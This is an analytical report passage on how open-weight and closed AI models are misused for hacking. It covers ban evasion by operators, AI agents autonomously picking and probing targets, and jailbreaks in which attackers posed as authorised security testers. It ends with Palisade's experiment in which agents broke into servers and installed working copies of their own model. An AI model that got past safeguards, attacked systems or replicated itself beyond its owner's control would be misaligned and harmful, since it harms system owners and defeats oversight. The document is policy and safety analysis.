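The formula treats a ban as final, but a banned operator can open another account. Let $T$ be the average number of days before a ban and $R$ the number of days the operator needs to get back in. Leaving aside everything else that might stop it, the agent then runs for a share of the time equal to

$$\frac{T}{T+R}.$$

If a ban comes after ten days on average, the agent runs 91 per cent of the time when getting a new account takes one day, and 25 per cent of the time when it takes 30 days.

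| Average time before a ban | Back in 1 day | Back in 10 days | Back in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 91% | 50% | 25% |
| 5 days | 83% | 33% | 14% |
| 1 day | 50% | 9% | 3% |

Only the ratio of $R$ to $T$ matters, so making the agent take ten times longer to return does as much good as catching it ten times faster. If $R$ is zero, bans have no effect, because the agent runs all the time however quickly the provider catches it.

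Several of the operators in Anthropic's 2026 report could easily return after a ban. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave life-science researchers in unsupported countries covert access to Claude. The platform's operator was back within days, and within weeks was using consumer subscriptions registered to new identities. One person in Bangladesh ran an automated fake-news program that rotated among 29 Claude accounts, so losing one would have left 28. Operators whom Anthropic links to Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, used nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's reasoning as training material for Alibaba's own models. When Anthropic banned them, the operators quickly moved their traffic to a second pool of accounts.

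Some operators don't need accounts of their own. A French-speaking hacktivist spent a month attacking European political parties, media and think-tanks using only stolen API keys, the codes that identify a paying customer's software to a provider. The hacktivist's program switched between keys and mixed its requests with those of the keys' owners. It tracked 42 organisations and broke into at least 14. For an operator like this, $R$ is the time it takes to switch to the next key.

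Identity checks ought to make $R$ longer. Anthropic's systems can require identification when they detect signs of abuse, such as resale of access or use from an unsupported country like China, Russia or Iran, and accounts that fail the check lose access. Checking only some customers spares most of them the trouble, but an operator who looks ordinary may never face a check. A check also does little about stolen keys, because the identity on file is the victim's.

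Determined people can also get past identity checks. Iranian propagandists in the report registered and verified their Claude accounts with foreign phone numbers. A Russian-speaking criminal group automated the identity checks at currency exchanges and online marketplaces, and ran fake verification pages that captured the session after a real person passed the real check. Anthropic doesn't report that the group used either method to open Claude accounts, but there is no obvious reason either would fail.

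Providers can do better by keeping a record of how an operator behaves. In the Bangladeshi case, Anthropic expected the operator to return and built detection around how the program behaved, which a new email address does not change. Companies also warn one another, as when OpenAI told Anthropic about someone who had come back after a ban on OpenAI's platform. The tip led Anthropic to an account producing fake grassroots tweets about Kenyan politics in batches of exactly 50.

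These cases probably make bans look weaker than they are. Anthropic chose them as the most notable it had found, not as typical misuse, and many of the operators had money, state backing or a criminal business to protect. People who give up after a first ban don't appear in case studies like these. Closing one account might well have stopped somebody like Rathbun's operator. No provider seems to publish how many banned customers return or how long they take, and both figures would be needed to estimate $R$.

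### Who keeps the logs

Most documented criminal activity has so far used closed models, according to *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models* (September 2026), a commentary from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank. This seems to count against the view that open weights are the main danger.

Part of the explanation may be that criminals want the best model. Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026), in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, report that until recently autonomous hacking tools needed closed frontier models, because smaller models that could run locally weren't good enough. They add that recent research suggests small models can now perform competitively, so this reason may be becoming less important.

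Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found GTG-1002's choice of Claude so odd that she suspected it was a message to Washington. She told CyberScoop that a Chinese state group could have built something in-house, and would have known that a company like Anthropic was likely to catch it: "So they did want to be seen." That is possible, but later cases make it less likely. After the publicity of November 2025, Anthropic kept finding spies among its customers, including a Russian operation that rebuilt its malware automatically whenever security software detected it. These groups can't all have been sending messages, and more probably thought Claude was worth the risk of losing an account, as one would expect if accounts are easy to replace.

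The other part of the explanation is that closed providers keep the logs. RUSI's examples of criminal use come from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, each describing what it had found. Happe and colleagues also base their account of criminal misuse largely on these three companies' abuse reports, and note that neutral statistics on language model use are scarce. In a separate study, Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, a subset of all its bans in that period. Nobody could assemble such a collection for a self-hosted model. Forrester's *Anthropic Catches Attackers Using Agents In The Act* goes as far as calling AI vendors the only parties that can see enough of how attackers use models.

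The effect on the record can be large. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 1,000 criminal campaigns, of which 200 use closed models and 800 use self-hosted ones. Closed providers find and describe one in five of the campaigns on their models, or 40. Police seizures or careless operators reveal one in a hundred of the self-hosted campaigns, or 8. Closed models would then account for 83 per cent of documented cases but only 20 per cent of actual ones. It could just as easily be true that criminals hardly use open models at all, and the published cases are compatible with both possibilities.

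Evidence of self-hosted misuse sometimes comes from a closed provider's logs too. In one of Anthropic's 2026 cases, a consultant, probably based in Bamako, used Claude to write a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service. The platform covers about 25 million SIM cards and produces a dossier on any phone number an officer enters. It runs on local models on the service's premises, so it kept running after Anthropic banned the consultant. If the consultant had also used a local model to write the software, Anthropic would probably never have learned of it.

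## One operator, open and closed models: the DeepSeek and Hermes campaign of 2026

A closed provider's logs revealed the Malian platform, but a hacking campaign that relied mainly on DeepSeek was discovered because the operator's AI agent accidentally published the operator's files. In response to a command the operator sent over Telegram, the agent started a file server in the operator's home directory. Anyone on the internet could then read the target lists, the API keys and the agent's session logs. Unit 42, the threat research team of the American security company Palo Alto Networks, found the files and published its analysis on 30 July 2026.

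The operator is a Chinese speaker in Zhuhai, in southern China, who also runs an automated news feed about newly disclosed software flaws. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the researchers believe the operator works independently of any government. Together, the operator and the agent tried to break into more than 460 targets.

### What each model did

The operator had set up four AI programs and connected them to seven families of models, both Western and Chinese.

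| Program | Model | How the operator reached it | Recorded use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes Agent | DeepSeek | Directly, through DeepSeek's own API | Finding targets and attempting attacks |
| Qwen Code | Qwen, GLM-5, Kimi, MiniMax | Directly, through Alibaba's API | Two sessions |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus | Through a third-party proxy | Connection tests and one request to install software |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | Through the same proxy service | Unknown, because no chat logs survive on the server |

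One person therefore used closed models, open weights hosted by their developer, and open weights hosted by another company, such as Z.ai's GLM-5 on Alibaba's service. Nothing in the recovered files points to self-hosting.

The proxy passed the operator's requests on to Anthropic and OpenAI. Unit 42 interprets it as a way to avoid tracing. That is probably right, but someone in Zhuhai would have needed a proxy anyway, because neither company offers its models in China.

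### An open framework is not an open model

Hermes Agent is an agent framework, like OpenClaw. Nous Research, an AI lab in New York, launched it in February 2026. According to *Hermes Agent Challenges OpenClaw*, it has since overtaken OpenClaw in daily tokens on OpenRouter. Hermes Agent can write and improve its own "skills", which are reusable instructions for particular jobs.

The framework's code is open source, so anyone can read, copy and change it, but its licence does not cover the model. Anyone who sets up an agent separately chooses the framework, the model and the server that runs it. The owner of the shop could run Hermes Agent on Claude, or a closed developer's framework on an open-weight model. Even when the framework is open source and the model is open-weight, every call to the model may go to a company's server, as it did in Zhuhai.

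Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* wrongly introduces Hermes Agent as one of DeepSeek's models, but later correctly describes it as connected to one.

### The session of 7 May

The best record of the agent working alone is a single session on 7 May 2026. The operator set an initial task, and Unit 42 recovered no further instructions, though some may have existed. The task was apparently broad, because the agent chose a completely different target when its first attempt failed.

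The agent first targeted Langflow, a tool for building AI applications with a known security flaw. It downloaded a public demonstration of the flaw and used FOFA, a search engine for internet-connected systems, to find 84 installations. One was running a vulnerable version, but the attack also depended on how the owner had configured the software, and it failed. The agent wrote that the number of systems it could break into was "probably 0" and that it should look for a more widespread flaw.

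The agent then compared how widely people use ten families of software, searched GitHub for attack code for flaws disclosed in 2026, and sorted the results by stars (GitHub's equivalent of likes). It chose n8n, a program for automating office tasks, partly because attack code for it had 258 stars. Choosing an attack by its popularity isn't sophisticated, but the agent apparently did it without anyone telling it to.

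FOFA listed 647,017 n8n systems worldwide, 25,209 of them in China. The agent sampled about 100 of the Chinese systems and probed roughly 40 to find out which version they were running. Most didn't respond. Three were running vulnerable versions, and one of these had the kind of web forms the attack needed, but all of the forms required a login. After rereading the attack code, the agent ruled out these forms because of the login requirement and scanned more than 50 other Chinese systems. None had a usable form, and the record ends there with no systems compromised.

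The owners' settings stopped the agent, so external controls worked in this case, but the sample was too small to show that the attack would have failed everywhere. If 3 per cent of the 25,209 systems had been vulnerable, a random sample of 100 would have missed all of them about one time in twenty, since $0.97^{100}$ is about 0.05. So as many as 750 systems could have been vulnerable, and perhaps more, because so many in the sample never responded. An agent with no set stopping point could have tried another hundred the next day.

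Unit 42 claims that the agent did hundreds of hours of manual analysis in minutes. This seems too generous, because an ordinary script can also check the versions of 40 systems in minutes, and the operator already used such scripts. But a script would not have decided to switch from Langflow to n8n, so any risk the agent added beyond existing technology came from that decision.

### The attacks that worked

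The operator also attacked systems by hand, with more success, extracting data from three organisations and running commands on 11 servers that host Marimo, a programming notebook. The operator spent several days on a Malaysian government body, refining the attack and later returning through a proxy. Unit 42 lists attempts on 12 other systems without confirming that they succeeded. The real total may be higher, since the operator had deleted a file listing an unknown number of further targets.

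All the confirmed victims come from the manual operations. Readers of Infosecurity Magazine's article would probably think otherwise, because it opens with a hacker who used language models to compromise systems across Asia.

Closed models may have helped with the manual attacks. The operator had given Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, full access to folders of attack code. Unit 42 calls the overlap between these folders and the successful attacks "notable", but couldn't verify that the operator used Codex there. If AI did help with the successful break-ins, the files point only to a closed model, although OpenAI's account of its refusals counts against this.

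### A host that could have refused

As far as the files show, every call the agent made to its model on 7 May went to DeepSeek's own servers. DeepSeek could therefore have refused the requests or closed the account, even though it had published the weights. Unit 42 reports no sign that it did either.

OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused requests that broke its policies, and that after further attempts its systems had flagged and disabled an account it believes is linked to the campaign. OpenAI did this before Unit 42 shared its findings.

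The difference came from how the two providers behaved, not from the published weights. A permissive host is one that could stop an agent but doesn't, so an agent there runs for as long as it would on its owner's hardware, whether the model is open or closed. If DeepSeek had kept its weights private and run its API in the same way, the session of 7 May would presumably have gone as it did. Publishing the weights therefore added little or no risk in that session.

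Published weights would have mattered more if DeepSeek had closed the account, because the operator could have taken the same model to another host. If DeepSeek had banned the operator every five days and switching hosts took an hour, the agent would still have run more than 99 per cent of the time, by the earlier formula for returning after a ban, $T/(T+R)$. But the operator had also set up Qwen, GLM-5, Kimi and MiniMax and could have switched to one of those about as quickly, so being able to keep exactly the same model would have helped little.

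Openness could also encourage hosts to be permissive. When several companies serve the same model, a strict host may lose customers to a lax one without preventing much harm, so each host has less reason to spend money on monitoring.

Using an open-weight model through a hosting company, unlike self-hosting it, still leaves a record with that company. The operator, DeepSeek and the systems that the agent probed on 7 May were all in China, so the Chinese police could presumably ask DeepSeek for the account's history.

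### Why the operator chose DeepSeek

Unit 42 suggests that Western providers' controls "likely" made their models less useful for autonomous attacks, and that this likely led the operator to choose the most permissive model. This is a reasonable guess, but the evidence is thin. The recorded Claude sessions contain no request to attack anything, so there was nothing for Claude to refuse. OpenAI's refusals are better evidence, but Unit 42 doesn't date them, and any that came after 7 May couldn't explain why the operator was already using DeepSeek.

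The operator may also have chosen DeepSeek for more ordinary reasons. It is available in China without an intermediary, its models are cheap and fairly capable, and the operator's news feed already used it to pick out software flaws that looked exploitable.

Unit 42 also doesn't establish whether the operator needed to jailbreak DeepSeek's model, though Hermes Agent comes with a skill for doing so. If the operator did need to, the model's trained refusals were some obstacle, and the main failure was in DeepSeek's monitoring, which a stricter host could have corrected. If the model helped without a jailbreak, anyone who downloaded it would get the same behavior, and a host could prevent it only by adding its own filters.

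One operator's case can't show how DeepSeek treats its customers in general. The company may well close accounts without announcing it. This operator also may not be typical, since the case is public only because of an unusually careless mistake.

### Claude Code with a DeepSeek model

In June 2026, Hunt.io, a company that tracks attackers' servers, found another directory that its owners had left open to the internet. Its *Suspected Chinese Operators Use Claude Code and DeepSeek* (2026) describes 2,431 files on one server, including stolen source code, attack scripts and hundreds of files of model output. The AI session logs run from 8 to 12 June.

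These operators broke into a Thai government system that held employees' national ID numbers, an Afghan government site where citizens file complaints, and two Taiwanese companies. They also scanned more than 5,890 government systems across ten countries. The AI tools wrote scripts, reworked attacks that had failed and built copies of login pages to capture passwords. But Hunt.io describes the break-ins as hands-on and, unlike Anthropic in the case of GTG-1002, doesn't estimate how much of the work the AI did.

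Hunt.io calls the arrangement a "two-model split", with Claude Code carrying out commands and DeepSeek-v4-pro doing the reasoning. This description is confusing because Claude Code is a framework, not a model. It runs on the user's own computer, and users can connect it to other companies' models. If these operators connected it to DeepSeek's model, that may have been the only model involved, and Anthropic may have received no requests it could have refused. Hunt.io doesn't establish whether any Claude model answered. It also doesn't say whether DeepSeek's model ran on DeepSeek's servers, another host's or the operators' own machines, so the case can't be assigned to any of the four routes.

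A summary by the security company Deepwatch sounds more certain than Hunt.io's report. It says the attackers tricked Claude by posing as authorised testers, and it attributes the campaign "with high confidence" to suspected Chinese state-sponsored operators. Hunt.io reports no such trick. It considers the evidence consistent with operators based in China but declines to name a group.

In September, Hunt.io's *Chinese-Speaking Operator Uses AI Agents to Target Government and Education Systems* (2026) described a separate campaign that also used commercial AI models. Its targets included the historical archives of the Kuomintang, a Taiwanese political party.

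### Taiwan: open frameworks, unnamed models

The largest of these intrusions took place in Taiwan in July 2026. Dream, an Israeli AI security company, recovered 1,395 files from the operation and published its findings on 12 August. *Autonomous AI agents hit Asian government in four-day breach* (Lagonsin, 2026) summarises them. Over about four days, up to eight agents at a time carried out 12 waves of attacks. The agents compromised 85 government accounts, extracted more than 2,500 personnel records and gained lasting access to a government web application.

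When the agents were blocked, they searched published security research for other methods, scored them by their chance of success and moved on to the best ones. Separate agents rechecked each finding before the system treated it as confirmed, a job people had done in the GTG-1002 campaign. The Taiwanese systems also had weaker defences than the ones the Zhuhai agent probed. Some passwords, for example, were predictable from employees' ID numbers.

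The models these agents used have not been reported. According to Lagonsin, Dream said only that the operators had combined "public AI models and open-source agent software". "Public" could mean that the models' weights were published or that the public could use the models, as with Claude. SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* identifies the software as Hermes and OpenClaw, but either framework could have been running on a closed model. Dream also found that the operators had got past the models' safeguards by presenting the work as authorised security testing. The same trick had worked on Claude, but it could work just as well on an open-weight model with trained refusals.

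Some press accounts treated open-source frameworks as if they were open-weight models. TechRadar's headline called the attack "fully open source". Punto Informatico's *Agenti AI cinesi attaccano agenzie governative di Taiwan* concluded that access to powerful open-source models makes such attacks almost free. That may be true in general, but it doesn't follow from what Dream found. Until someone identifies the models, the Taiwan intrusion isn't evidence for or against publishing weights.

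### What others have confirmed

All three accounts come from companies that sell security products and gain when customers worry about AI-driven attacks. Unit 42's report ends with a list of Palo Alto Networks products that could help. All three companies worked from files that the attackers had left behind, so their cases may overrepresent careless operators.

The Taiwan intrusion has the most outside support. Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* (2026) reports that Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs confirmed that overseas hackers had attacked government agencies in July and that its cybersecurity institute had issued alerts from 20 July. The ministry named OpenClaw as an example of the agents used, but it doesn't seem to have confirmed Dream's figures or identified a model. The Straits Times' *Taiwan says it was targeted in AI-driven hacking campaign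 in July* reports that Dream declined to share its data with Reuters.

The ministry's statement is also hard to reconcile with the claim that the attack was fully autonomous. CNN's report, republished as *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* (2026), quotes Kenny Huang, chairman of the Taiwan Network Information Center, who believed this was the first disclosed case of a fully automated attack on a government. It also quotes the ministry describing a "hybrid approach" that combined conventional hacking with AI agents. Cris Thomas, a researcher at the security company Semgrep, told Reuters that somebody still had to choose the target and set the objective. Accounts also differ on how far the intruders got. Lagonsin writes that they moved into Taiwan's nuclear safety agency, while The Straits Times reports only that they scanned it for weaknesses.

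For the Zhuhai campaign, OpenAI has confirmed only that it refused requests and disabled the account, and it has an interest in showing that its safeguards work. No government or model company is known to have confirmed Hunt.io's findings. Hunt.io published server addresses and file fingerprints that other researchers can use to check the infrastructure, but not to identify which model did the work. If the requests in either campaign went through DeepSeek's servers, the company's logs could show what the operators asked for and whether the model refused. DeepSeek doesn't appear to have commented on either case.

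## Capability and price: the UK AI Security Institute's comparison

The operator in Zhuhai left the autonomous work to a DeepSeek model, although Claude and GPT-5.4 were also connected. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which estimates how far open-weight models like DeepSeek's trail closed ones at hacking. It compares two open-weight models, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, with earlier closed models.

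### Seventy short tasks and one long attack

The first part of the study used 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, such as breaking into a website or taking a program apart to see how it works. The easiest 18 suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest eight usually need an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

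The second part was a simulated attack on a company's network, with 32 steps spread over about 20 computers. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each, four times the length of a typical vending run.

The long attack is better evidence about agents than the short tasks are. The model has to plan, remember which passwords it has found and recover from dead ends, much as the shop agent has to remember what it ordered and from whom. Small differences in reliability also compound over many steps. A model that gets each step right 98 per cent of the time would complete 32 steps in a row about 52 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent, it would do so only 19 per cent of the time. Real agents can retry a step, so the true difference is smaller. The attack tests whether a model can keep going, but because it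 has a last step, it doesn't test what the model does with a goal that never ends.

GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. Overall it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a closed model that was seven months older and had not been among the best at hacking.

AISI concludes that the capability lag is now 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The new range in effect describes one model, GLM-5.2, which was four months behind on the short tasks and nearly seven on the long attack. DeepSeek V4-Pro's lag on the long attack must be at least seven months. The 2025 figures come from internal tests, so outsiders can't easily check how much the lag has narrowed.

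AISI treats the long attack as weaker evidence because it has only a few simulated networks for testing one. Nobody defends these networks, they have no security software, and a model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. When a model stalls, AISI can't tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan. Only the ability to sustain a plan would matter to a shop owner. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. It also warns against drawing conclusions about abilities other than hacking.

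Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, is less cautious and suggests that the larger gap on the long attack fits a pattern in which open-weight models look strong but generalise less well than proprietary ones. He may be right, but he co-founded Anthropic, which sells proprietary models.

### Kimi K3 gets further

On 23 July AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published a joint test of Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model reached step 17 of the long attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of its ten runs. Four closed models had already completed it, the best two in six and seven runs out of ten.

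Kimi K3 did less well at turning known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. The most serious outcome in this test is running code of the attacker's choosing on the target. Kimi K3 did not achieve this in any of the 41 tasks, while the best closed models achieved it in 20 on average.

Moonshot later released the weights, as TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports. Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities, also found in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* that Kimi K3 was much more reliable over long runs than earlier open-weight models. GLM-5.2 had often completed the early stages of Irregular's challenges but never finished one. So the weakness AISI found in long runs may not last, although the joint assessment doesn't convert Kimi K3's results into a lag in months.

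### What a lag in months measures

yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, counts the lag from the earliest date on which any closed model scored at least as well as the open-weight one. On the general index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June 2026, which GPT-5.4 had matched 3.4 months earlier. But the best closed model by then, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. The lag therefore describes how long ago closed models were at GLM-5.2's level. It doesn't tell anyone how long open-weight models will need to reach Fable 5's. AISI makes a similar point about hacking. Two closed models of April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps it had ever seen, and the 4 to 7 months don't predict when open-weight models will follow.

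Other organisations have measured the lag with different tests. CAISI (2026) found, as AISI did, that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 at hacking, but in general ability it matched only GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* covers a Lyptus Research study of the longest hacking tasks models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take humans. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several estimates of the lag, including a general one and one for hacking that uses the newer GLM-5.3.

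| Measured by | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Hacking, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Hacking, long attack | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months |
| CAISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| CAISI | General | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| Lyptus Research | Hacking, by length of task | Open-weight models as a group | 5.7 months |
| Epoch AI | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
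| Epoch AI | General | The best since January 2026 | 4 months |

These figures agree fairly well, but each is rough. Epoch AI also expresses its general lag as 8 points on its capabilities index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. The index scores are uncertain too. Epoch AI gives the open-weight Kimi K2.6 a score of 151.6, with a range of about 148 to 159. That range includes the 158.2 scored by GPT-5.5, which came out the same week.

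Popular tests may also overstate the abilities of open-weight models. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones, which developers can't train for, and finds that the public ones understate the lag by almost a factor of two. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding, but on CAISI's own software test it scored well below the older Opus 4.6. Private tests can also make the lag look longer than it is, because testers often run open-weight models through third-party hosts, which may serve them badly.

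There is less evidence about long-running agents outside hacking. METR, a research organisation, measures how long a task AI agents can complete, but it skips some models because its capacity is limited, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reports that GLM-5.3 ranked second to Claude Fable 5 on FrontierSWE, a test of difficult software projects, and GLM-5.2 ranked fifth. These rankings are better than the results of AISI's long attack would suggest.

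Vending-Bench 2 most closely resembles running the shop. Its simulated year includes dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds. Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy would earn about $63,000, and Epoch AI says even the top models earn a small fraction of that. An owner who wants to leave a shop to an AI agent for a year may not have a good option, whether open-weight or closed.

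### What $1,000 buys

A full run of AISI's long attack costs about $85 on Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 on GLM-5.2 and $1.19 on DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. Opus averages 85 cents per million tokens in this run, far below the $5 per million input tokens that Willison gives, presumably because an agent resends its history with every call and providers charge less for text they have already processed.

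With $1,000, an attacker could therefore buy 11 runs on either Opus model, 21 on GLM-5.2 or 840 on DeepSeek V4-Pro. If the runs are independent, the earlier formula for a provider's chance of noticing an agent also gives the chance that at least one run succeeds.

| Chance of success per run | 11 runs (Opus) | 21 runs (GLM-5.2) | 840 runs (DeepSeek V4-Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 69% | 89% | Over 99% |
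| 1% | 10% | 19% | Over 99% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 2% | 57% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If DeepSeek V4-Pro succeeded once in a thousand runs, an attacker who spent $1,000 on 840 runs would have a 57 per cent chance of at least one success. Opus would need to succeed in about 7 per cent of its runs to match that for the same money. But if DeepSeek can't get past a certain step at all, more runs won't help. AISI's ten runs are too few to tell these situations apart. A model with a 5 per cent chance of finishing would fail all ten about 60 per cent of the time, so the results don't show whether an attacker with $1,000 and a DeepSeek account would succeed.

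*louismegatron's shortform* used METR's data to calculate that running a Chinese open-weight model twice would usually match the best American models and still cost less. A reader objected that the calculation treated the runs as independent. louismegatron then checked the results task by task and found that, on tasks beyond a certain length, Kimi K2 almost always failed while the best closed models sometimes succeeded. Repeated runs wouldn't help much with those tasks, though louismegatron still expected them to help with tasks that both kinds of model could do.

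An Anthropic test that Willison quotes leaves the same question open. On 100 difficult hacking tasks, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4 per cent of trials and Claude Mythos Preview in 6 per cent. If the tasks were all equally hard, two tries with GLM-5.3 would succeed about 8 per cent of the time ($1-0.96^2$), more often than one try with Mythos Preview. But if GLM-5.3's successes all came from the same four tasks, a second try would gain nothing on the other 96.

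Repetition also has to be practical. The shop's owner can't run the same shop 840 times and keep the best year. An attacker can see at once whether a break-in has worked, but each failed attempt on a real network might alert somebody. Cheap runs are most useful to someone like the Zhuhai operator, who had a list of more than 460 targets and could move on to another when an attack failed.

A cheap model can save money even when a task needs only one attempt. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid an average of $12.50 per task for Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. The price gap is smaller for the newest general models. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that GLM-5.3 scores 60 on the Artificial Analysis index at $0.68 per task, while Claude Opus 5 scores 63 at $2.34.

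All these prices are for hosted models and leave out the cost of the hardware a self-hoster would need. Willison found nine companies serving GLM-5.2 through OpenRouter, almost all at the same price, so a customer banned by one host could switch to another without paying much more.

### A model that never refused

Capability tests measure what a model can do when it doesn't refuse. AISI and CAISI tested the closed American models with their system-level safeguards switched off, which an ordinary customer can't do. SaferAI, a nonprofit, looked at whether models would refuse.

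According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive hacking tasks and none of its biology tasks with possible harmful uses. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test on it. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos concluded that "The frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk". For users who didn't disguise their requests, Opus 4.7 was almost useless for hacking, so the slightly weaker GLM-5.2 was the better tool.

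A user who does disguise requests may find the difference smaller. The operators in the GTG-1002 campaign, for example, got Claude to help by posing as security testers. Closed models also vary in how well they resist jailbreaks. The Next Web reports that the nonprofit FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of forbidden request, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The companies can patch these models, but until they do, an attacker using closed models faces less resistance than Opus 4.7's refusals suggest.

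Z.ai could have trained GLM-5.2 to refuse more, so the model's willingness isn't simply a result of publishing the weights. Users could then have trained the refusals away, though often they wouldn't need to. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few of AISI's tasks, and AISI got past the refusals by asking again.

Resistance to agent hijacking is more likely than other safeguards to remain in place after a model's weights are released, because it protects the agent's owner, who has no reason to remove it. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 may resist hijacking through prompt injection better than other Chinese open-weight models do.

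### Time to prepare

The lag matters for marginal risk because the most capable agents run under provider-side controls until open-weight models catch up. AISI argues that this gives defenders time to prepare. Defenders with access to the best closed models can use them to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have comparable models without the same safeguards. Providers can also use some months of logs to learn how such agents misbehave, including agents whose owners mean no harm.

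The value of the time depends on how quickly defenders fix weak systems. Suppose they fix half of those remaining every $h$ months. When an open-weight model catches up after $L$ months, the share still unfixed is $2^{-L/h}$. The speeds in this table are invented.

| Time to fix half | Lag of 10 months | Lag of 7 months | Lag of 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 3% | 9% | 25% |
| 6 months | 31% | 45% | 63% |
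| 24 months | 75% | 82% | 89% |

A shorter lag hurts defenders most in the middle row. Defenders who take two years to fix half of their systems are mostly unprepared even with the longer lag.

The argument also assumes that defenders can use the closed model. Saxe objects in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that they often couldn't, and that they had been denied access to Mythos at about the time GLM-5.2 gave attackers a nearly comparable agent they could run unobserved. If he is right, much of the lag was wasted. He also expects a black market in hosting for open-weight models, which would let attackers avoid both provider-side controls and the cost of their own hardware. But his claim that there is "no stopping" such attackers is overstated. It ignores external controls, and GLM-5.2 stalled at step 11 of an attack on an undefended network.

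Publishing a fix can help attackers, because it shows where the flaw was. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned the security fixes in six Firefox releases into working attacks before users had received the updates, at roughly $1,000 per release. Defenders therefore have to deliver fixes quickly as well as write them.

A developer can give defenders more time to prepare by holding back the weights, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) puts the planned delay at two weeks. If defenders take six months to fix half of their systems, adding two weeks to a four-month lag would cut the unfixed share from 63 to about 60 per cent. The security partners with early access presumably gained more.

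## Agents that carry their own weights: Palisade's replication experiment

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, an AI agent can copy them too. In May 2026 Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, reported that agents had broken into deliberately vulnerable servers and started working copies of a language model there. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov et al., 2026) describes the experiment, which matters here because no model provider controls such a copy.

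### What replication takes

UK AISI's *RepliBench*, a 2025 set of tests, divides an agent's replication into four abilities: obtaining its model's weights, installing them on new machines, acquiring money or computing power, and persisting, which means keeping its access and avoiding shutdown. The best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 task families, but on only nine when given the hardest versions. Models failed an identity check that required forged photographs, and they struggled to get weights past realistic defences or to set up copies that would last.

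These results are old. Air and colleagues cite a later AISI report, from December 2025, in which measured ability rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025, but that report also predates the newest models Palisade tested. RepliBench also scores each part separately, so a model that passed every part might still fail to combine them.

Publishing a model's weights removes one obstacle to self-replication, because an agent running on the model already has the weights on its own machine or can download them. An agent running on Claude would have to steal Claude's weights from Anthropic. An agent that breaks into computers instead of renting them also avoids most identity checks and doesn't need money.

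OpenAI and Anthropic once treated autonomous replication as an ability that required safeguards. According to Air and colleagues, OpenAI has since moved it to a research category that doesn't delay releases, and Anthropic has dropped it from the thresholds for its stricter safeguards.

### The experiment

In the main tests, each run used two isolated environments on one server. One held the agent and a set of model files, and the other ran a website with a planted flaw. Air and colleagues gave the agent a single prompt to break in, obtain login details and install the model and its agent framework in the second environment, with no further help. They counted a run as a success only if the new copy answered requests.

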